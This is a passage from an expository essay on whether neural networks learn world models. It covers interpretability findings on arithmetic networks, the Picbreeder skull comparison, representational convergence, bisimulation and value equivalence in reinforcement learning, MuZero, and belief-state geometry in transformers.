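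Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In one group of its neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were very similar on this measure. A network that received the codes for the two input numbers side by side formed a torus instead. They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally and that all these networks use one family of shapes.

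Their own measurements are consistent with a real difference. When they compared how networks respond to changes in the two codes, the distributions for ordinary and constant attention differed strongly, although neither of the older measures separated every pair of networks. Two networks can form similar discs in their first layer and still use them differently later. Counting a torus and a disc as the same is also a weak form of agreement, because flattening the torus into a disc brings opposite numbers together. That loss causes the pizza algorithm's characteristic errors, so the difference matters for predicting where a network will fail.

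Researchers also disagree about how language models do ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that several medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles for repeating features such as the last digit, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and promote the answers that fit. The two accounts may partly describe the same computation, because a neuron that responds to one stretch of a helix would look like a heuristic about a range of numbers. But if a model gets most of its answers by combining heuristics, no single operation in it corresponds to addition, much as no single operation in Othello-GPT seems to find the legal moves.

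### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave alike on every possible input. Each takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing which of 15 variants would be the parents of the next generation. Over many generations, they arrived at a picture of a skull. The second network had the same layers but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

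Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, because the networks' only inputs are points in the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons' pictures show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The networks also respond differently when someone changes a single weight. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays largely intact. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best and published the full set so readers could check whether the examples were typical.

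They say the second network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, several times in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, and that these may limit how well large models generalise, create and learn.

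The second network might contain orderly features spread across many neurons, which pictures of single neurons would not show. To test this, the researchers looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The second network still looked disorderly, and the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the hypothesis. The networks differ in history as well as training method, since people selected Picbreeder's images over many generations and may have favoured networks that produced interesting variants. Changing a weight also differs from presenting an unfamiliar input. The conventionally trained network already draws every point in its domain correctly, so it has no unfamiliar inputs there on which to fail. The experiment shows that orderly parts make a network easier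 to modify, which matters if it has to learn something new, but a network can draw this skull without them.

The evidence from larger models is thin. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. But these six trials are also consistent with GPT-3 using one mechanism for addition and misreading the numbers in the second question.

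### Computing with scrambled codes

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted state that looks meaningless without the key, but anyone with the key can decrypt it to get the result of the same step in the original computation.

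A simple, insecure code for the 12-hour clock illustrates the idea. Represent each hour m by the remainder when 2 to the power m is divided by 13. The codes for the hours from 1 to 12 are then

2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7, 1.

Multiplying the codes of two hours and taking the remainder after dividing by 13 gives the code of their sum. For 3 + 4, this gives 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves 11, the code for 7. The method works for every pair of hours, but the sizes of the codes indicate little about the order of the hours. The code for 4 is 3, which is smaller than the code for 3 (8) but larger than the code for 1 (2).

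A network that computed this way could act perfectly even if researchers searching it for familiar geometry found nothing. A linear probe would also do poorly, because decoding a secure version requires a complicated calculation. The network would therefore have no world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

The example still has some structural correspondence. Multiplying the codes exactly mirrors adding the hours, so the dynamics match even though the geometry does not. Encrypted computation therefore supports theories that count any such match as resemblance, but it is a counterexample to theories that require a resemblance an investigator could recognise.

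Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why brains and trained networks tend towards simpler codes. This point and Braun and colleagues' result about noisy weights both suggest that recognisable structure is common because it is computationally efficient or robust.

### Do capable networks converge?

Some researchers think these pressures are strong enough to lead capable networks to nearly the same representation. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that independently trained networks use incompatible coordinates but share much of their geometry. One of his methods describes each input by the angles between its activation and those of a shared set of examples. These descriptions are often so similar across two networks that researchers can connect the early layers of one to the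 later layers of the other without further training. The algebra of A does not guarantee similar angles, since stretching the hidden states by diag(10, 1) changes angles as well as distances. Where the method works, training has led both networks to similar angles, even though many others would have produced the same outputs.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blogger's account of the dispute, explains their argument. Some training methods give similar representations to things that occur together more often than they would by chance, as word embedding models do with the months. Photographs and captions record the same world, so if neither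 loses any information, the same things occur together in both. A vision model and a language model trained this way should therefore learn the same similarities between things.

The condition about losing information is hard to meet. A caption rarely gives the angle of the light, and a photograph of two people does not show that one owes the other money. But Huh and colleagues also offered evidence. They compared the nearest neighbours chosen by models that processed images with those chosen by models that processed the matching captions, and found more agreement among more capable models.

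Koepke and colleagues challenged that evidence in 2026. According to the same account, vision and language models agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 13.5% of the time when choosing from 1,024 examples, but only about 0.1% of the time when choosing from 15 million. Two models may agree in a small collection because only one other picture shows a dog, whereas among millions of pictures each can choose a different dog. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew, so the measure still worked at the larger size. Agreement between vision and language models also fell when each image had 11 or 12 captions, since several neighbours could then be equally good.

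These figures are evidence against a shared fine-grained geometry, but the models still agree far more often than they would by chance. Two unrelated models would match on a neighbour about once in 1,000 attempts in the small collection and once in 15 million in the large one. The observed agreement is about 140 times the chance rate in the small collection and about 15,000 times in the large one. The models probably share broad groupings, such as dogs with dogs, but differ on which two dogs are most alike.

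Agreement among networks is only indirect evidence that their representations resemble the world, since two models may have learned the same statistics of what people photograph and write about. Even if all networks converged on the same representation, that would not show it was necessary, because a network whose hidden states are arranged in the shape of two elephants can classify digits as accurately as one with orderly states.

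## World models that discard detail

A network with distorted geometry can still contain all the information about its domain. Other models leave out most of the domain, and some of these still guide action perfectly. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards, have worked out when it is safe to merge several states of a domain into one, as a homomorphism does. They use "world model" in the stronger sense of a model of how states change.

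### Merging states

Suppose a street musician works in a district with six corners, where First Street and Second Street each cross a west, a middle and an east avenue. Each minute she can play, change streets along her avenue, or try to walk one avenue east or west. Changing streets always works, but crowds block one in five walks between avenues, leaving her where she was. Playing at either corner on the east avenue earns one coin a minute, and nothing else earns anything.

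To plan her day, she needs to know which avenue she is on but not which street. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig gave a general test for when states can share one entry in a model, called bisimulation. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it, two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of merged states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a),

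where r is the reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of arriving somewhere in C. The definition mentions the groups that it is supposed to produce, so finding them takes several rounds, starting with all six corners in one group:

1. Playing earns a coin only at the two eastern corners, so these split from the other four.
2. A walk east reaches the eastern group with probability 0.8 from the middle corners and never from the western ones, so these split too.
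3. The two corners on each avenue now agree on every reward and every probability, so the splitting stops.

This leaves three states, one for each avenue. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that solving a reduced model of this kind also solves the original problem. Suppose that a coin loses a tenth of its worth for every minute the musician has to wait for it. Playing on the east avenue forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best plan from the middle avenue is to walk east and then play, and its worth V satisfies

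V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V),

which gives about 8.78. The same calculation gives 7.71 for the west avenue. These figures are exact for all six corners, although the model contains no streets.

Now suppose the audience moves to First Street, so that playing on the east avenue earns a coin there and nothing on Second Street. The three-state model then has no correct reward for playing in "east", and no single action in "east" is right at both corners. If the old reward is kept, a musician at the eastern corner of Second Street will play forever without earning anything. If she always changes streets when she is on the east avenue, she will never play at all. Repeating the rounds of splitting with the new rewards separates all six corners, so none can be merged.

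Bisimulation is also very strict. If crowds block 21% of walks from the middle to the east avenue on Second Street, and 20% of all other walks between avenues, no two corners are bisimilar, even with the original audience. Yet the best plan is worth 8.78 from one middle corner and 8.77 from the other. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states, which combines the difference in their rewards with the distance between the states they lead to. The distance is zero only for bisimilar states, and it sets an upper limit on how much two states can differ in value. A planner can then merge states that are close but not bisimilar, with a known limit on the resulting error in value.

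### Correct values from a false model

Bisimilar states have to agree on every action, but an agent may need its model only to compare certain plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined a more flexible standard. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Given any guess v at what each state is worth, the "Bellman update" for π produces a new guess from the next reward and the old guess for the next state s′:

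(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where E is the average over what may happen and γ is the discount, 0.9 for the musician. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and guesses, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them.

That choice determines how much of the environment the model has to get right. The musician has 6 × 4 = 24 combinations of corner and action, counting walking east and walking west separately. Each has five free transition probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others, which makes 120 in all. Suppose the policies together try every action at every corner, but the guesses assign the same worth to both corners of an avenue. Under a bound that Grimm and colleagues prove, acceptable models can then differ along at most 6 × (24 − 4 × 3) = 72 dimensions. If the guesses can also differ between the two corners of an avenue,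 the bound is 6 × (24 − 4 × 6) = 0, and only the true model remains.

They also show that when a model is too simple to capture everything, training it to predict transitions as accurately as possible can lead to wrong updates, even when another model of equal complexity would give the right ones.

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues dropped the guesses and required only that the model give the correct long-run value of each chosen policy. Such a model can be plainly false. For example, a model might have every successful walk between avenues end on First Street. With the original audience, which pays at both eastern corners, it would still give the right value for every policy that ignores the street.

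The false model gives the wrong value for a policy that distinguishes the streets. Suppose the musician walks east, plays if she reaches the eastern corner of First Street, and walks back west if she reaches the eastern corner of Second Street. If she starts in the middle of Second Street, she never leaves that street and never earns a coin, but the false model assigns this policy a value of 8.78.

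Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that gives the correct value of every deterministic policy always leads to an optimal plan, and that several different models can meet this condition. The guarantee can fail if the requirement leaves out even one policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

### MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero showed in 2019 that an agent could learn a model of this kind and plan with it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

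- s₀ = h(observations) turns the board or screen into a hidden state.
- (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) takes a hidden state and an imagined action and gives a reward and the next hidden state.
- (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ) gives a probability for each possible next action and an estimate of the state's value.

To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of predicted futures. It applies g to one action after another, using p to decide which actions to explore and v to evaluate where they lead, and tends to pick the action the search tried most often. Each search ran 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

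During training, MuZero encodes a position from a recorded game and applies g once for each of the next five actions played. It then adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the game's result or a later estimate, and the action probabilities match those produced by the search. Training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board, or compare it with the true state of the game. Grimm and colleagues later showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on its error in value equivalence.

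In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games. In Go, its search matched one that used the true rules even when both had 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

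### Unfamiliar policies

MuZero's success does not show that its model is accurate. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually produced.

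For the agents' own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, up to 10 steps on the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied their training data. He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions for the cart and four for the other tasks. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger its model's error. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least for the cart and the spacecraft. Such a model cannot easily guide an agent to a better policy, because its estimates do not show that the policy is better.

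In a further experiment, the researchers removed the guidance of p, so that the search explored all actions equally, and replaced the estimates of v with random play inside the model. The result then depended on the model alone. This search had some success with the cart, though far less than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. When the researchers restored p, planning did better than following p alone for the cart and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

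The function p therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions like those in the training data, where the model is most accurate. This means that in Go, a search guided by p can match one with the true rules even if the model is inaccurate about moves that MuZero would never search. He and colleagues did not study board games, however. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did, and found that the hidden states were better in Go and Gomoku than in Atari games. The model became less accurate over longer simulations in both kinds of game, but planning corrected enough of the errors for MuZero to play well. To inspect the hidden states, the researchers also trained the model to reconstruct the observations, and this extra training may have made the states more faithful than MuZero's own.

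Recent work on agents still uses models like MuZero's, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as an example of a world model designed for planning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) contrasts models that predict hidden states with models that predict observations, such as the next frames of a video. Newer "world-action models" learn to predict observations and actions together. For Zhu, all of these models need to capture only what is useful for prediction and decisions. Predicting observations uses capacity on irrelevant detail, but He and colleagues suggest that it may help a model generalise when data are scarce, because each observation provides more to learn from than a reward.

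### Belief states

Language models initially train by predicting text, without rewards, so what they can safely discard depends on what they have to predict. If hidden conditions produce the text, the best possible predictor has to track the probability of each condition. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each digit x, the observer updates the belief η by the rule

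η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing x and moving from one state to another. The rule discards the states that could not have printed x, reweights the rest and moves them one place on.

Suppose the observer sees "01". These must be the two fixed digits, so the random digit is next. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "10". A predictor that merged the two cases would predict the next digit just as well, but would predict the one after it less accurately.

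Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. They first trained one on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The belief states for this process form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear probe of the final layer's 64 numbers recovered that fractal. The probe also worked on inputs they had not used to fit it, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

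In the process that produced the fractal, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, so the fractal does not show that the network keeps more information than next-token prediction requires. A second process made this testable, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. It generates two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs followed the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

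However, the researchers could recover this geometry only by combining the activations of all the layers, because no single layer contained it. The last layer may well discard distinctions that do not affect the next token.

Here the network mirrors an ideal observer's uncertainty rather than the machine that prints the digits. The first process has only three hidden states, but its fractal has a point for every belief an observer could reach. Infinitely many machines could print digits with exactly the same statistics, and a network could not learn from any amount of text which one was real. In games such as Othello and chess, the two kinds of structure coincide, because an ideal observer who knows the moves so far also knows the board.

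These experiments show matching geometry in very small systems, with at most five hidden states. Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations or test whether the network calculates its beliefs by anything like the update rule. The linear arrangement is not necessary for accurate prediction. They cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

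### Training a network to predict its own activations

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a transformer keeps a complete belief state at each token, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Teoh and colleagues add a second objective called next-latent prediction. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation, hₜ₊₁, from the current one, hₜ, and the next token, xₜ₊₁. The transformer learns to produce activations that make this prediction possible, while still predicting the next token. After training, the transformer can run without the small network.

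For the machine with the three-part cycle, suppose the transformer had the same final activation after "01" and "10", and the next digit was 0 in both cases. The small network would then receive identical inputs and predict the same next activation. But the digit after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and one activation cannot predict both. To meet both objectives, the transformer must therefore already have different activations after "01" and "10". Teoh and colleagues prove more generally that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, its final activation contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

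They also claim that the method produces compact world models, but the theorem does not establish this, because a complete copy of all the earlier tokens would also contain everything relevant to the future. The evidence for compactness comes from experiments, including one in which they trained four versions of a transformer on the random walks through Manhattan. The "effective dimensions" in the table measure how many directions the activations mainly vary in. Vafa and colleagues devised the compression and detour tests.

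| What the network learned to predict | Effective dimensions | Compression score | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next token | 160.1 | 0.65 | 85.0% |
| Several future tokens | 57.7 | 0.64 | 95.0% |
| Several future tokens, jointly | 215.8 | 0.32 | 87.0% |
| The next token and the next activation | 52.7 | 0.71 | 95.0% |

The network trained with next-latent prediction had the most compact activations, but the one trained to predict several tokens came close and handled detours equally well. The least compact network handled detours slightly better than the ordinary one, so a more compact network is not always more reliable.

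The advantage was clearer in a planning task. Each problem listed the connections of a graph in which several paths lead out from a centre, and the network had to write out the path that ends at a given point. The first step is hard because the network has to look ahead to see which path is right. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly all the problems on three sizes of graph, and none of the other methods did so on all three. But in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the best version raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and it predicted the next token slightly less well than the ordinary model.

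### The range of tasks

Which relations a model has to keep depends on the range of tasks it is used for. A taxi that had to make only one legal move could treat all intersections with the same legal moves as identical, but on a longer ride it has to tell them apart. The transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan did tell them apart.

Yamin and colleagues define a similar standard for agents that may face different environments. Two environments are "control-equivalent" for a set of goals if the same actions are nearly optimal in every state for every goal. Suppose crowds block 20% of the musician's walks between avenues in one city and 40% in another. If her only goal is to earn coins from the original audience, the best plan in both cities is to walk east and play, so she does not need to remember which city she is in. Even if two environments are not equivalent, an agent can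 sometimes treat them alike, because one action may be good enough in both.

A wider range of goals removes this freedom. If someone offers the musician a bet that at least seven of her next ten walks will succeed, she should accept in the first city and decline in the second. Richens and colleagues' theorem uses such bets to recover the probabilities, and the estimates become more precise as the goals become longer.

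A model that is ideal for one task can therefore be a poor starting point for another. When the audience moves to First Street, a musician who can still read the street signs can build a new model with six states. An agent whose encoder has already merged the corners has to learn a new way of encoding what it sees. Learning a new reward for each state isn't enough, because its inner states no longer contain the distinction that the new reward depends on.
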